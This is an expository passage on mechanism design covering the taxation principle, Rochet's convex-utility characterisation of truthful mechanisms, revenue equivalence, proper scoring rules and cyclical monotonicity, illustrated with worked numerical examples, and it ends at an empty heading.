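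The converse holds under further conditions. The proof starts with all the side trades that a non-negligible share of the population would welcome after some lie. If a few of these trades, repeated as often as necessary, add up to zero, a finite group can gain by lying and then making the trades among themselves. Otherwise, a standard theorem on convex sets guarantees prices at which none of the side trades has a negative value, and at these prices the mechanism amounts to letting each person choose from a linear budget set. Unlike the theorem about competitive equilibrium, this result doesn't assume efficiency or a smooth domain of types.

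Hammond and Guesnerie distinguish goods that people can exchange among themselves from goods that they can't. Only exchangeable goods need linear prices. The general budget set is

p · x ≤ m(z),

where x lists the net trades in exchangeable goods, p their prices, z the goods that cannot change hands, and m(z) what a person may spend if he has chosen z. The function m can have any shape.

### The income tax as a menu

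An income tax has this form. Each person chooses an income z, which the tax authority can observe, and may spend m(z) = z − T(z) in ordinary shops, where T(z) is the tax. William Vickrey in 1945 and James Mirrlees in 1971 analysed such taxes in models with a continuum of people, where each person's type is their skill.

Suppose the tax is 20% on the first 30,000 euros of income and 40% on anything above that. The menu then includes earning 30,000 and keeping 24,000, and earning 50,000 and keeping 36,000. Someone who produces 25 euros an hour needs 1,200 hours for the first option and 2,000 hours for the second, and someone who produces 50 an hour needs half as long. As with Erika's price tag, the authority can publish this menu or run it as a direct mechanism by asking people for their hourly output.

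Conversely, any truthful mechanism that assigns incomes and taxes is a tax schedule, since it can attach only one tax to each income. The authority therefore can't, regardless of income, charge 10,000 euros to people who could produce 50 euros an hour and nothing to everyone else, because the more productive would claim to be less productive. Dasgupta and Hammond showed in 1980 that the ideal tax on ability gives people a reason to misreport even if the authority can also see how many hours they work. Hammond takes Guesnerie's taxation principle to mean that people the authority can't tell apart must face the same budget after all taxes and subsidies.

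A tax schedule with rising rates depends on income being hard to exchange. If a person who earns 50,000 euros can secretly report 20,000 of it under the name of a friend who earns 10,000, the two friends' combined tax falls from 16,000 to 12,000. If everybody could do this freely, Hammond's 1987 result would apply to income too, and the tax schedule would have to be linear.

### Finite economies

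No real economy is a continuum, so the results are useful only if something similar holds for large numbers of people. One idea is to quote each person the price that would clear the market among everyone else. Nobody can then affect his own price, so honesty is a dominant strategy. But the trades need not balance. In a village with five people of type 25 and five of type 35, sellers face a price of 20.56 euros and buyers one of 19.44. Each person trades 5.56 jars, and the official pays out 31 euros more than he takes in. In a village of a thousand with the same mix, he is still about 25 euros short, or 2.5 cents a head.

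Barberà and Jackson showed how much efficiency is lost when trades must always balance. They studied exchange rules that always balance, are truthful, leave nobody worse off than not trading, treat people alike and let nobody change another person's result without changing his own. As Córdoba and Hammond report, such a rule can only let people trade in proportions fixed in advance. If the price depended on how much people said they wanted to trade, they would misstate the amount, as Peter did in the village of ten. Suppose an official fixed the price of honey at 18 euros when the competitive price was 20. Villagers of type 25 would sell 3 jars each. Those of type 35 would want 7 but get only 3, and would still value another jar at 22 euros, while the sellers would value one at 18. Barberà and Jackson concluded that such rules do not become even approximately efficient as the economy grows,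 because the number of fixed proportions rises too slowly to cover the possible trades.

Córdoba and Hammond avoid this conclusion by dropping the requirements that a mechanism treat people alike and that nobody affect others without affecting himself. They set one person aside to balance the trades and divide the rest into two groups of about equal size. The mechanism works out competitive prices from each group's reports and offers them to the other group, so no report affects the sender's own prices. Because these prices only roughly clear the market, the mechanism adjusts them slightly and charges a fee that rises with the square of the amount traded, which tends to leave a small surplus of every good. The person set aside receives whatever remains, but if he would rather not trade, nobody trades.

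A person can then gain by lying only if the balancing agent would otherwise have cancelled all trade and the lie prevents it. For almost all populations in the class that Córdoba and Hammond consider, the chance that honesty fails to be an equilibrium among n people is at most

δ / (√n · (ln n)^(3/2)),

where δ is a constant that depends on the population. The bound falls by a factor of about 28 between a hundred people and ten thousand. Higher fees make failure less likely but keep the trades further from the competitive ones. Córdoba and Hammond conjecture that no exactly truthful mechanism could do all this for general preferences.

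More is possible if we only want strategic behaviour to have good results in large economies. Mas-Colell and Vives (1993), in *Implementation in Economies with a Continuum of Agents*, assume that the designer knows the distribution of types and require that a small change in the distribution of reports never change anyone's trade abruptly. If the competitive allocation is such a mechanism's only equilibrium result in the continuum, then every Bayesian equilibrium in a large finite sample is very likely to be almost efficient. They give an example in which this conclusion fails because the mechanism is discontinuous.

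### When the distribution of types is uncertain

Mas-Colell and Vives left open the case in which the designer doesn't know the distribution. Hammond's theorem formally covers this case, since the mechanism computes ν from the reports, but truthfulness can then be a very weak requirement. Suppose a bridge would cost every citizen of a large country 100 euros, and the government will build it if the average reported value is above 100. The bridge is worth 150 euros to 60% of the citizens and 40 euros to the others. Honest reports average 106, so the government builds it, and 40% of the citizens lose 60 euros each. None of them can gain by lying, because one report doesn't move the average. But if all of that 40% reported zero, the average would be 90, and the government wouldn't build the bridge.

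The economist Felix Bierbrauer has argued on these grounds that when the distribution of types is uncertain, individual incentive compatibility may not be enough, and the designer must also consider what groups of like-minded people would do. In the continuum, each opponent of the bridge is indifferent between honesty and lying, but in any finite country he has a slight reason to report zero. Hammond grants that mechanisms providing public goods in a continuum are formally strategy-proof but have no counterparts that are even approximately strategy-proof in large finite economies. Honey is different because each villager's own report determines how much he gets.

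### Who discovered the taxation principle

Hammond proved the equivalence for large economies, but later authors cite him for the result with any number of agents. Ron and colleagues do so for auctions with finitely many bidders, and Córdoba and Hammond cite the first theorem of his 1979 paper for exchange economies in general. The proof hardly changes when the result is extended to any number of agents.

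Vladimir Burkov and his colleagues in Moscow reached the finite version independently. Burkov's fair play principle, which gives each subordinate its best plan, dates from between 1969 and 1971. It is the sufficiency half of the equivalence and came about a decade before Hammond's paper. The theorem Burkov published with Enaleev in 1985 contains both halves. Textbooks from Burkov's school prove necessity by building the menu as Hammond does, from all the plans the agent can reach by changing its message. Novikov, who belongs to the school, regards the two traditions' results as parallel, since neither side cited the other.

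By 1985, Guesnerie's name for the principle was familiar enough that Rochet used it in the title of a paper, "The Taxation Principle and Multi-Time Hamilton–Jacobi Equations", two years before his better-known work on prices and convexity.

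## Why is a truthful buyer's utility convex in its type?

The taxation principle turns a truthful mechanism into a menu. If a buyer's utility is linear in its type, the indirect utility function U can replace this menu. U gives the utility that each type θ gets from its best option. It is convex, its slopes are the goods that the buyer receives, and the prices follow from it. The result goes back to Jean-Charles Rochet's 1987 paper, "A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Rationalizability in a Quasi-linear Context". Rochet (2024) recalls in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* that he built on a theorem about convex functions by Tyrrell Rockafellar.

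### Options as straight lines

Suppose a seller has several goods. A buyer's type is now a list θ = (θ₁, θ₂, …) of what each good is worth to him. An option consists of a payment p and a list y = (y₁, y₂, …) of the amount of each good he gets, or his chance of getting it. If the values of the goods simply add up, his utility from the option is

θ·y − p = θ₁y₁ + θ₂y₂ + … − p.

For a fixed option, the buyer's utility is an affine function of the type, meaning a linear function plus a constant. With one good, its graph is a line with slope y and vertical intercept −p. With two goods, it is a plane.

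Take Erika's menu of nothing for 0, an even chance of the piano for 250 and the certain piano for 600, and plot Peter's utility from each option against his value v. Nothing for 0 is a horizontal line at height zero. The line for the even chance starts at −250, rises by half a euro for each euro of value and crosses zero at 500. The line for the certain piano starts at −600 and rises twice as fast. Peter takes whichever option has the highest line at his value, so

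U(v) = max{0, v/2 − 250, v − 600}.

The graph of U is flat up to 500, has slope ½ from 500 to 700, and has slope 1 after that. Its slope never decreases, because as the type increases, one line can overtake another only if it is steeper.

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. U is 0 at a value of 400 and 200 at a value of 800, so the line between these points has height 100 at 600, while U(600) is 50. U is convex for every menu. Suppose Peter doesn't yet know whether the piano is worth 400 or 800 to him, and both are equally likely. If he must choose now, he chooses like someone who values it at 600 and expects to gain 50. If he can wait, he takes nothing at 400 and the certain piano at 800, and expects to gain 100. Waiting never lowers his expected gain, whatever the menu, because he could still make the same choice at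 both values.

A subgradient of U at θ is the slope y of a line or plane that touches the graph at θ and never lies above it:

U(θ′) ≥ U(θ) + y·(θ′ − θ) for every θ′.

At a value of 600, the only subgradient of Erika's U is ½. At 700, where the graph bends, every slope from ½ to 1 is a subgradient.

### The characterisation and its proof

Suppose a direct mechanism gives a buyer of type θ the goods y(θ) for a payment p(θ), and let U(θ) = θ·y(θ) − p(θ) be the buyer's utility from reporting honestly. Rochet showed that the mechanism is truthful if and only if U is convex and y(θ) is a subgradient of U at θ for every type θ.

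For the proof, consider a buyer of type θ who claims to be θ′. His utility is

θ·y(θ′) − p(θ′) = U(θ′) + y(θ′)·(θ − θ′).

That is, he gets what type θ′ gets, adjusted for how much more or less the same goods are worth to him. The truth-telling inequality therefore becomes

U(θ) ≥ U(θ′) + y(θ′)·(θ − θ′),

which is the definition of a subgradient of U at θ′. If the allocation always consists of subgradients, no lie pays. If no lie pays, the allocation always consists of subgradients, and U is convex because U(θ) is the highest of many affine functions of θ, one for each possible report.

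The characterisation applies to a mechanism whose payments we know. If we have only an allocation rule, we would have to check whether its allocations are subgradients of some convex function, which holds exactly when the rule satisfies Rochet's cyclical monotonicity condition.

The proof depends on utility being linear in the type. Suppose we measured Peter's type by his years of piano lessons, t, and the piano were worth 100√t euros to him. At a price of 600 euros, he would buy it after 36 years of lessons. From then on his utility would be 100√t − 600, which rises more and more slowly, so it would not be convex. Rochet and Choné (1998), in *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening*, note that such a simple characterisation is impossible without linearity.

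In this example we can restore linearity by using the value 100√t as the type. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) does the same in general by taking the type to be the list of the buyer's values for every outcome. If a piano and its stool are worth more together than apart, the type has three entries, for the piano, the stool and the pair. The list can become very long. Some combinations of values may also be impossible, so the set of types may have gaps. Frongillo and Kash fill these gaps by defining U at a missing type as the utility a buyer of that type would get from the menu.

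### Recovering the prices

Rearranging the definition of U gives

p(θ) = θ·y(θ) − U(θ).

The price is the value of the goods minus what the buyer gains. At a value of 800, Erika's U has slope 1 and height 200, so the price is 800 − 200 = 600. At 600, it has slope ½ and height 50, so the price is ½ × 600 − 50 = 250. On the graph, the tangent to U at the buyer's value meets the vertical axis at minus the price.

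A designer can therefore start from U, because any convex function with slopes between 0 and 1 describes a truthful way to sell a single good. For example, U(v) = v²/2,000, for values between 0 and 1,000, has slope v/1,000, so a buyer with value v gets the good with that probability. He pays v²/1,000 − v²/2,000 = v²/2,000, which is 320 at a value of 800. These probabilities and payments form the averaged menu of the two auctions with two bidders, in which a chance q of winning cost 500q².

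Participation requires only that U never be negative. The slopes of U are amounts of goods, which cannot be negative, so U never falls when a value rises. It is therefore enough to check the type with the lowest values. Rochet and Choné look for a monopolist's best price schedule by choosing U directly.

U also determines the lowest price at which Erika could add a quarter chance of the piano to her menu. This price is the largest value of v/4 − U(v), which is 125 euros, reached at v = 500. For any option y, the largest value of θ·y − U(θ) over all types is the convex conjugate of U at y.

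### A menu for two goods

Suppose Erika sells a lamp for 4 euros and a vase for 5, or both for 7. Write θ₁ for the lamp's value to a buyer and θ₂ for the vase's. Then

U(θ) = max{0, θ₁ − 4, θ₂ − 5, θ₁ + θ₂ − 7}.

The table gives five buyers' utility from each option.

| Type (lamp, vase) | Nothing, for 0 | Lamp, for 4 | Vase, for 5 | Both, for 7 | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
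| (1, 6) | 0 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (5, 4) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| (6, 2) | 0 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| (6, 3) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

The graph of U over the plane of all possible types is a surface made of four flat pieces, one for each option. A buyer takes only the lamp if he values it at more than 4 and the vase at less than 3, since adding the vase costs him 3 euros. He takes only the vase if he values it at more than 5 and the lamp at less than 2. He takes both if he values the lamp at more than 2, the vase at more than 3 and the two together at more than 7.

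Someone who knew only U could work out the prices. Near type (5, 4), U rises by one euro for each extra euro of either value, so a buyer of that type gets both goods. The price is the buyer's value minus U, which is 5 + 4 − 2 = 7. Near type (6, 2), U rises only with the lamp's value, so a buyer of that type gets only the lamp, at a price of 6 − 2 = 4.

The subgradient at (5, 4) is (1, 1), and the inequality at (6, 2) requires

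U(6, 2) ≥ U(5, 4) + 1·(6 − 5) + 1·(2 − 4) = 2 + 1 − 2 = 1.

The inequality holds because U(6, 2) is 2 and the right side is 1. A buyer of type (6, 2) would get that 1 by claiming to be of type (5, 4), since he would then pay 7 for goods worth 8 to him.

A buyer of type (6, 3) lies on a fold in the surface, where two flat pieces meet. He is indifferent between the lamp for 4 and both goods for 7, so both (1, 0) and (1, 1) are subgradients there. So is (1, q) for every q between 0 and 1, meaning the lamp and a chance q of the vase. The formula gives this option a price of 6 + 3q − 2 = 4 + 3q. The mechanism is truthful whichever of these options it gives him, and U does not determine which. But the folds have no area in the plane, so if types are distributed continuously, the probability of meeting such a buyer is zero. Rochet and Choné therefore state that the allocation equals the gradient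 of U, its only subgradient at that point, for almost every type.

### One good

With one good, a function is convex if its slope never falls, so a buyer with a higher value must get at least as much of the good. Apt and Heering (2022), in *Characterization of Incentive Compatible Single-Parameter Mechanisms Revisited*, show this directly from the truth-telling inequalities. For two values x < z, these require

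z·(y(z) − y(x)) ≥ p(z) − p(x) ≥ x·(y(z) − y(x)).

The left inequality stops type z from claiming to be x, and the right one stops type x from claiming to be z. Both can hold only if (z − x)(y(z) − y(x)) ≥ 0, so y(z) is at least y(x). This is why Erika could not find prices that would sell the piano only to buyers who value it at less than 500.

Since the slope of U at v is y(v), U itself is the area under the allocation rule, and the price formula becomes

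p(v) = v·y(v) − ∫₀ᵛ y(s) ds − U(0).

Under Erika's three-option menu, a buyer gets the piano with probability ½ if he values it between 500 and 700 euros, and for certain if he values it above 700. For a buyer who values it at 800, the area under this probability curve is ½ × 200 + 1 × 100 = 200. This area is his utility, so he pays 800 − 200 = 600. Equivalently, he pays for each increase in probability at the value where it occurs, which comes to ½ × 500 + ½ × 700 = 600.

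Conversely, these payments make any rule truthful if its allocation never falls as the value rises. A buyer with value v who claims to have value z loses

∫ᵥᶻ (y(z) − y(s)) ds

compared with honesty. If z is above v, the rule gives nobody between them more than it gives z, so the loss cannot be negative. If z is below v, both the direction of the integral and the sign of the difference reverse, and the same conclusion follows.

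Apt and Heering point out that earlier accounts of this result used calculus that fails for a posted price. Those accounts computed the payment by integrating s·y′(s), where y′ is the slope of the allocation rule y. Under a posted price of 600, the chance of getting the piano jumps from 0 to 1 at a value of 600 and is constant elsewhere, so y′ is zero wherever it exists and the integral gives a payment of 0. The formula with the area under y gives the correct price of 600. Apt and Heering prove that for every rule whose allocation never falls, however many jumps it has, the payments from this formula are the only ones that make it truthful, up to a constant.

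Convexity also reduces the number of truth-telling conditions to check. With 100 possible values there are 9,900 conditions, but the 198 between neighbouring values are enough. For example, if a buyer with value 600 would not claim 700, the extra chance of getting the good is not worth the extra payment to him. It is worth even less to a buyer with value 500, so if that buyer would not claim 600, he will not claim 700 either. Frongillo and Kash, generalising a 2012 result by Carroll, prove that for any convex set of types (one that contains every point between any two of its members), a mechanism is truthful if nobody gains by claiming to be a nearby type.

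### When the allocation determines the payments

In the one-good formula, the allocation rule determines utility up to the constant U(0), so the payments in two truthful mechanisms with the same allocation rule differ by the same amount for every type. Economists call this revenue equivalence, and Myerson's 1981 paper established it for auctions of a single object.

This result explains why the second-price auction and the half-report auction both raised about 333 on average. In each, a bidder with value v wins with probability v/1,000, and a bidder with value 0 gains nothing, so the expected payment must be v²/2,000. The same holds for an auction in which everybody pays his own bid, win or lose, as long as the bidder with the higher value wins, so a bidder with value 800 bids 320 in equilibrium. Hammond's argument that all villagers must receive the same transfer is another instance. Efficiency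 fixed how much honey each type got, so the transfers in a truthful mechanism were determined up to a constant.

The argument extends to several goods if every type between two possible types is also possible. Along the straight line from one type to another, U is a convex function of a single variable, and its slope depends only on the allocation. In the lamp-and-vase menu, the line from (0, 0) to (5, 4) consists of the types (5s, 4s), for s from 0 to 1. Buyers on this line take nothing until s = 7/9 and then take both goods, so U rises by 9 × 2/9 = 2. U also rises by 2 if we go first to (5, 0), gaining 1 as the lamp's value rises from 4 to 5, and then to (5, 4), gaining another 1 as the vase's value rises from 3 to 4.

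Krishna and Maenner (2001), in *Convex Potentials with an Application to Mechanism Design*, proved revenue equivalence for every implementable rule when the set of types is convex and the agent's value for each outcome is a convex function of its type, such as a linear one. They also proved it under a separate set of conditions on how smoothly the allocation and the values vary.

Revenue equivalence can fail if the set of types has gaps. Suppose Erika knows that Peter values the piano at either 400 or 900, and she wants to sell it only if he values it at 900. Any price between 400 and 900 makes it optimal for him to report his value truthfully. Frongillo and Kash give an example with three types, who value each unit at 0, 1 and 2 and receive 0, 1 and 2 units respectively. If the lowest type pays nothing, one unit can cost anything from 0 to 1. If the seller chooses 0.50, the price of two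 units can still be anything from 1.50 to 2.50.

Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues (2009), in *Characterization of Revenue Equivalence*, found the exact condition for revenue equivalence for any allocation rule and any set of outcomes. For two outcomes a and b, the price of b can exceed the price of a by at most the smallest amount by which anyone who gets b values it above a. Otherwise that person would claim to be a type that gets a. Comparisons through other outcomes may tighten this limit, and reversing the roles of a and b gives a lower limit on the same price difference. Payments are unique up to a constant if and only if the two limits coincide for every pair of outcomes. If Peter's value can be anything from 0 to 1,000 and Erika sells to him above 600, both limits on the difference between his price for getting the item and for not getting it are 600. If his value can only be 400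 or 900, the limits are 400 and 900.

When there are finitely many outcomes, Heydenreich and colleagues show that the limits coincide if the set of types is connected (roughly, all in one piece) and values change continuously with the type. This is because types on either side of the border between those that get a and those that get b can be almost identical, and so have almost the same values. Without continuity, the limits can differ. In one of their examples, types are numbers from 0 to 1. Outcome a is worth 1 to types below ½ and nothing to the others, while b is worth ½ to everyone. If each type gets the outcome it values more, the prices of a and b can differ by anything up to ½ in either direction.

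With infinitely many outcomes, even continuous values are not enough. Suppose a landlord asks Peter for his ideal room temperature and sets it, and Peter loses one euro of comfort for each degree away from his ideal. Honesty is optimal if the landlord charges nothing, but also if he charges 50 cents per degree, because by claiming an ideal one degree lower Peter would save 50 cents and lose a euro of comfort. In the honey village, the loss from a small lie was only the square of its size, so even small differences in payment would have tempted people to lie. Here the loss is proportional to the size of the lie. Peter's utility from a given temperature is highest when that temperature is his ideal, so it is not convex in his type, and Krishna and Maenner's condition does not apply.

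Lotteries over finitely many outcomes fall between these cases. Chung and Olszewski (2007), in *A non-differentiable approach to revenue equivalence*, prove that payments are unique up to a constant if we can get from any type to any other in steps as small as we like without the total distance growing beyond a fixed bound. The set of types need not be connected. In their example, a worker's cost is c for one task and 0, c or 2c for another, depending on ability, where c can be any number between 0 and 1. The types form three separate line segments, one for each ability, that come arbitrarily close together as c approaches zero.

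### Several agents

With several agents, all of this holds for each agent once we fix the others' reports. Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson (2022) state in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* that an agent's utility must be convex in its own type for every choice of the others' reports.

For example, the lamp-and-vase menu is what the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism offers a bidder whose only rival reports 2 for the lamp, 3 for the vase and 7 for both. The lamp then costs 7 − 3 = 4 and the vase 7 − 2 = 5. If the rival instead reports 4, 5 and 9, the separate prices stay the same but the pair costs 9. The function is now

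U(θ) = max{0, θ₁ − 4, θ₂ − 5, θ₁ + θ₂ − 9},

and a bidder of type (5, 4) takes only the lamp and gains 1 instead of 2.

Truthfulness does not require an agent's utility to be convex in the others' types. Erika could charge Peter 400 for the piano if a second person reports a value above 500, and 600 otherwise. If Peter values the piano at 700, his utility jumps from 100 to 300 when the second person's report rises above 500, but he cannot influence that report. The constant in revenue equivalence may also depend on the others' reports. Erika could pay Peter a tenth of the second person's reported value without giving him a reason to lie.

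In the Bayesian version, we average over the others' types instead of fixing their reports. If those types are independent of the agent's own, its expected utility from any report is still affine in its type, so its interim utility is convex.

### Payments for honest forecasts

The proof of Rochet's characterisation uses only the fact that the payoff from each report is affine in the agent's true type. Frongillo and Kash therefore drop goods and money from the statement. They write A(θ′, θ) for the payoff of an agent of type θ who reports θ′, and assume that it is affine in θ. Honesty is then optimal if and only if there is a convex function G such that

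A(θ′, θ) = G(θ′) + d(θ′)·(θ − θ′),

where d(θ′) is a subgradient of G at θ′. In a sale, G is the indirect utility and d is the allocation.

The same theorem covers scoring rules, which pay a forecaster according to his forecast and the outcome. The forecaster's type is his belief, for instance that it will rain tomorrow with probability 0.7. For a given forecast, his expected payment is the average of the payments for rain and for dry weather, weighted by his probabilities, so it is affine in his belief. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if an honest forecast maximises his expected payment.

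Suppose an employer pays a forecaster 100 euros minus 100 times the squared error, where the outcome counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.7 earns 91 euros if it rains and 51 if it doesn't. The table gives the expected payment to a forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.7.

| Forecast | Payment if it rains | Payment if dry | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
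| 0.5 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 91 | 51 | 79 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 19 | 75 |

Each forecast acts as an option on a menu of bets, and the forecaster does best by choosing the bet meant for his own belief. An honest forecaster with belief q has an expected payment of G(q) = 100(1 − q + q²), which is convex. At q = 0.7, G has value 79 and slope 40. Its tangent line there reaches 91 at q = 1 and 51 at q = 0, which are the two payments attached to that forecast. An employer can therefore design a proper scoring rule by choosing any convex function and using its tangent lines to set the payments.

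Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery proved this characterisation in 2007 for convex sets of beliefs. Frongillo and Kash extended it to sets with gaps, such as beliefs that come only in steps of 0.01. Every rule that is proper for the restricted beliefs extends to one that is proper for all the beliefs in between, because a forecaster with an in-between belief could choose the best bet on the existing menu. Knowing that forecasters never hold in-between beliefs therefore doesn't let an employer use scoring rules that would otherwise encourage lying.

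## Which allocation rules can be given prices that make them truthful?

Suppose Erika has decided who should get what but hasn't set any prices. If utility is linear in the type, she can look for a convex function whose slopes are the goods she assigns, but she may not be able to guess one, and many values are not linear in anything. Rochet's 1987 theorem gives a test for whether truthful prices exist that needs only the allocation rule and each type's value for each outcome. It requires quasi-linear utility, but the values can take any form.

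### Three customers and three pastries

A café sells three kinds of pastry, a, b and c, and has plenty of each. It has three types of customer, and the owner wants type A to get a, type B to get b and type C to get c. The table shows how much each type values each pastry, in euros.

| Type | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Pastry b is worth 1 euro more than a to type A, so b must cost at least 1 euro more than a, or A will take it. For the same reason c must cost at least 1 euro more than b, and a at least 1 euro more than c. If p(a), p(b) and p(c) are the prices, then

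p(b) − p(a) ≥ 1, p(c) − p(b) ≥ 1 and p(a) − p(c) ≥ 1.

The left sides add up to zero and the right sides to 3, so no prices work.

Checking two types at a time does not reveal this problem. If only A and B came to the café, the owner could give a away and charge 1 euro for b. A would gain 1 euro by taking B's pastry and B would lose 2 by taking A's, for a total of −1. Weak monotonicity requires this total to be at most zero for every pair of types, and all three pairs in the café pass. The failure appears only when A takes b, B takes c and C takes a, because each then gains 1.

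Rochet's condition, cyclical monotonicity, extends the pair test to cycles of any length. Write y(θ) for the outcome that the rule gives to type θ. For any types θ₁, θ₂, …, θₙ, let each take the outcome of the next one, and let the last take the outcome of the first. The condition is that their gains add up to no more than zero:

[v(θ₁, y(θ₂)) − v(θ₁, y(θ₁))] + … + [v(θₙ, y(θ₁)) − v(θₙ, y(θₙ))] ≤ 0.

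Rochet's theorem is that an allocation rule is implementable if and only if it satisfies cyclical monotonicity, which means that no group of types can raise the total value of what they hold by exchanging outcomes among themselves. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) applies the same test to matching markets by checking whether any finite exchange of partners would raise total output.

The café's problem disappears if c is worth only 1 euro to type B and a is worth only 1 euro to type C. The gains round the cycle are then 1, −1 and −1, and prices of 0, 1 and 0 make the rule truthful.

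| Type | a, for 0 | b, for 1 | c, for 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 3, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B (0, 2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C (1, 0, 2) | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Types A and B are each indifferent between two pastries here. If b costs 1.50 and c costs 0.75, every type strictly prefers its own pastry.

### Why the condition is necessary and sufficient

Necessity takes one line of algebra. If the payments p make the rule truthful, type θₖ does not gain by claiming to be θₖ₊₁, so

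v(θₖ, y(θₖ₊₁)) − v(θₖ, y(θₖ)) ≤ p(θₖ₊₁) − p(θₖ).

If we add these inequalities around a cycle, each payment appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The right sides therefore sum to zero, so the gains on the left sum to at most zero.

Suppose the original café has equally many customers of each type, and each type claims to be the next, with the last claiming to be the first. Whatever its prices are, the café sells as many of each pastry and takes in the same money as it would if everyone were honest. Yet the customers as a group are better off, so honesty cannot have been best for all of them. *Detecting Profitable Deviations* (Rahman 2011) develops this connection between incentives and detection. There, the principal may also observe information correlated with the agent's type, and an allocation is implementable if and only if every lie that is almost undetectable is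 almost unprofitable.

Sufficiency is harder, because someone has to produce the payments. It helps to look for utilities instead. As in the linear case, a type t who claims to be s gets the utility U(s) of type s, plus the difference between the two types' values for the outcome of s,

ℓ(s, t) = v(t, y(s)) − v(s, y(s)).

Truthfulness therefore requires U(t) ≥ U(s) + ℓ(s, t) for every pair of types s and t. Conversely, if a function U satisfies all these inequalities, the payments p(θ) = v(θ, y(θ)) − U(θ) make the allocation rule truthful.

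We can treat ℓ(s, t) as the length of a road from s to t, where lengths may be negative. The total length of a cycle equals the total gain when each type in it takes the previous type's outcome, so cyclical monotonicity means that no cycle has positive length. Fix a starting type θ₀, and let U(t) be the supremum of the lengths of all routes from θ₀ to t with finitely many stops.

This definition gives a finite number. Any route from θ₀ to t becomes a round trip when we add the road back to θ₀, and round trips have length at most zero, so the route's length is at most −ℓ(t, θ₀). The inequalities also hold, because any route to s followed by the road from s to t is a route to t. This proves the theorem for infinitely many types as well as for three.

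In the original café, the trip from A to C to B and back to A has length 3, so a route could grow without limit by repeating it. In the repaired café, the longest routes from A have length −2 to B and −1 to C, so the payments are 2 for a, 4 for b and 3 for c. Subtracting 2 from each gives prices of 0, 2 and 1, which work as well as 0, 1 and 0.

### Rockafellar's theorem

Rockafellar proved the linear case in 1966, as a theorem about convex functions. Suppose a rule assigns a list of numbers y(θ) to every point θ of a convex set. These lists are subgradients of some convex function if and only if

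(θ₂ − θ₁)·y(θ₁) + (θ₃ − θ₂)·y(θ₂) + … + (θ₁ − θₙ)·y(θₙ) ≤ 0

for every cycle of points. This is Rochet's condition for a buyer whose utility is θ·y − p. Rochet describes his own theorem as the observation that Rockafellar's result holds for arbitrary utility functions, and recalls that Rockafellar, who was visiting Paris at the time, encouraged him to generalise it. The set of types need not be convex either, and Frongillo and Kash point out that this makes Rochet's proof a generalisation of Rockafellar's theorem even when utility is linear.

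The abstract of Rochet's *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987) compares the result with revealed preference theory, which concerns whether some utility function could explain a consumer's purchases. The obstacle there is also a cycle, in which the consumer's choices rank one bundle above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.

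With several goods, truthfulness requires a kind of symmetry as well as monotonicity. Take a lamp and a vase, each worth between 0 and 1 to the buyer, in hundreds of euros. Let a buyer of type (θ₁, θ₂) get the lamp with probability (θ₁ + θ₂)/2 and the vase with probability (1 + θ₂ − θ₁)/2. Every pair of types passes the pair test, because their gains from swapping allocations add up to minus half the squared distance between the types. A truthful buyer's utility rises with the value of a good at a rate equal to the probability of getting it. If we go from type (0, 0) to type (1, 1) by raising the lamp's value first, the lamp's probability averages ¼ while its value rises, then the vase's does the same, and utility rises by 50 euros. If we raise the vase's value first, both averages are ¾ and utility rises by 150 euros. Since type (1, 1) can't have two different utilities, no prices make this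 rule truthful.

The rule fails because a higher value for the vase raises the chance of getting the lamp, but a higher value for the lamp lowers the chance of getting the vase. Prices can make a smooth rule truthful only if these two effects are equal. Consumer theory has a similar requirement, called Slutsky symmetry.

### The lowest utilities and the tree of constraints

Rochet's 2024 retrospective finds the highest payments a seller can charge while keeping a given rule truthful and every buyer willing to take part. It starts every route from a fictitious type that values everything at nothing, gets nothing and pays nothing. The length of the longest route from there to a real type is the lowest utility that type can have, which Rochet calls its informational rent. This rent depends on which types are possible but not on how common they are.

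Suppose there are four possible types of buyer for the lamp and the vase. The table shows the good the seller wants each type to have, and the length of the longest route to that type when we allow one, two or three roads. Each type's price is its value for the good it gets minus the length of the longest route to it.

| Type (lamp, vase) | Gets | One road | Up to two | Up to three | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
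| (4, 1) | lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 5) | vase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| (2, 9) | both | 0 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| (6, 6) | both | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

A buyer of type (2, 9) could claim to be of type (1, 5) and get a vase worth 4 euros more to him than to that type, so he must gain at least 4 euros. A buyer of type (6, 6) could claim to be of type (2, 9) and get both goods, which are worth 1 euro more to him than to that type, so he must gain at least 5 euros. Other chains of false claims don't raise these minimum gains, and the resulting menu has the lamp at 4 euros, the vase at 5 and both at 7.

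The longest routes from the fictitious type form a tree. In this example, one branch goes to (4, 1) and another goes through (1, 5) and (2, 9) to (6, 6). Each link is a binding constraint, meaning that the type at its far end is indifferent between its own option and the option of the type before it. For a single good under the usual assumptions, the tree is one line from the lowest type to the highest.

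With several goods, the tree can change with the allocation. If the seller gives type (2, 9) only the vase, that type pays 5 instead of 7. The longest route to (6, 6) now runs through (4, 1) and has length 2, so the seller can charge 10 for both goods. If the types are equally common, this raises her revenue, since she loses 2 euros on type (2, 9) and gains 3 on type (6, 6). Rochet argues that problems with several goods are hard because the seller cannot tell which constraints will bind until she has chosen the allocation.

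### When is it enough to check pairs?

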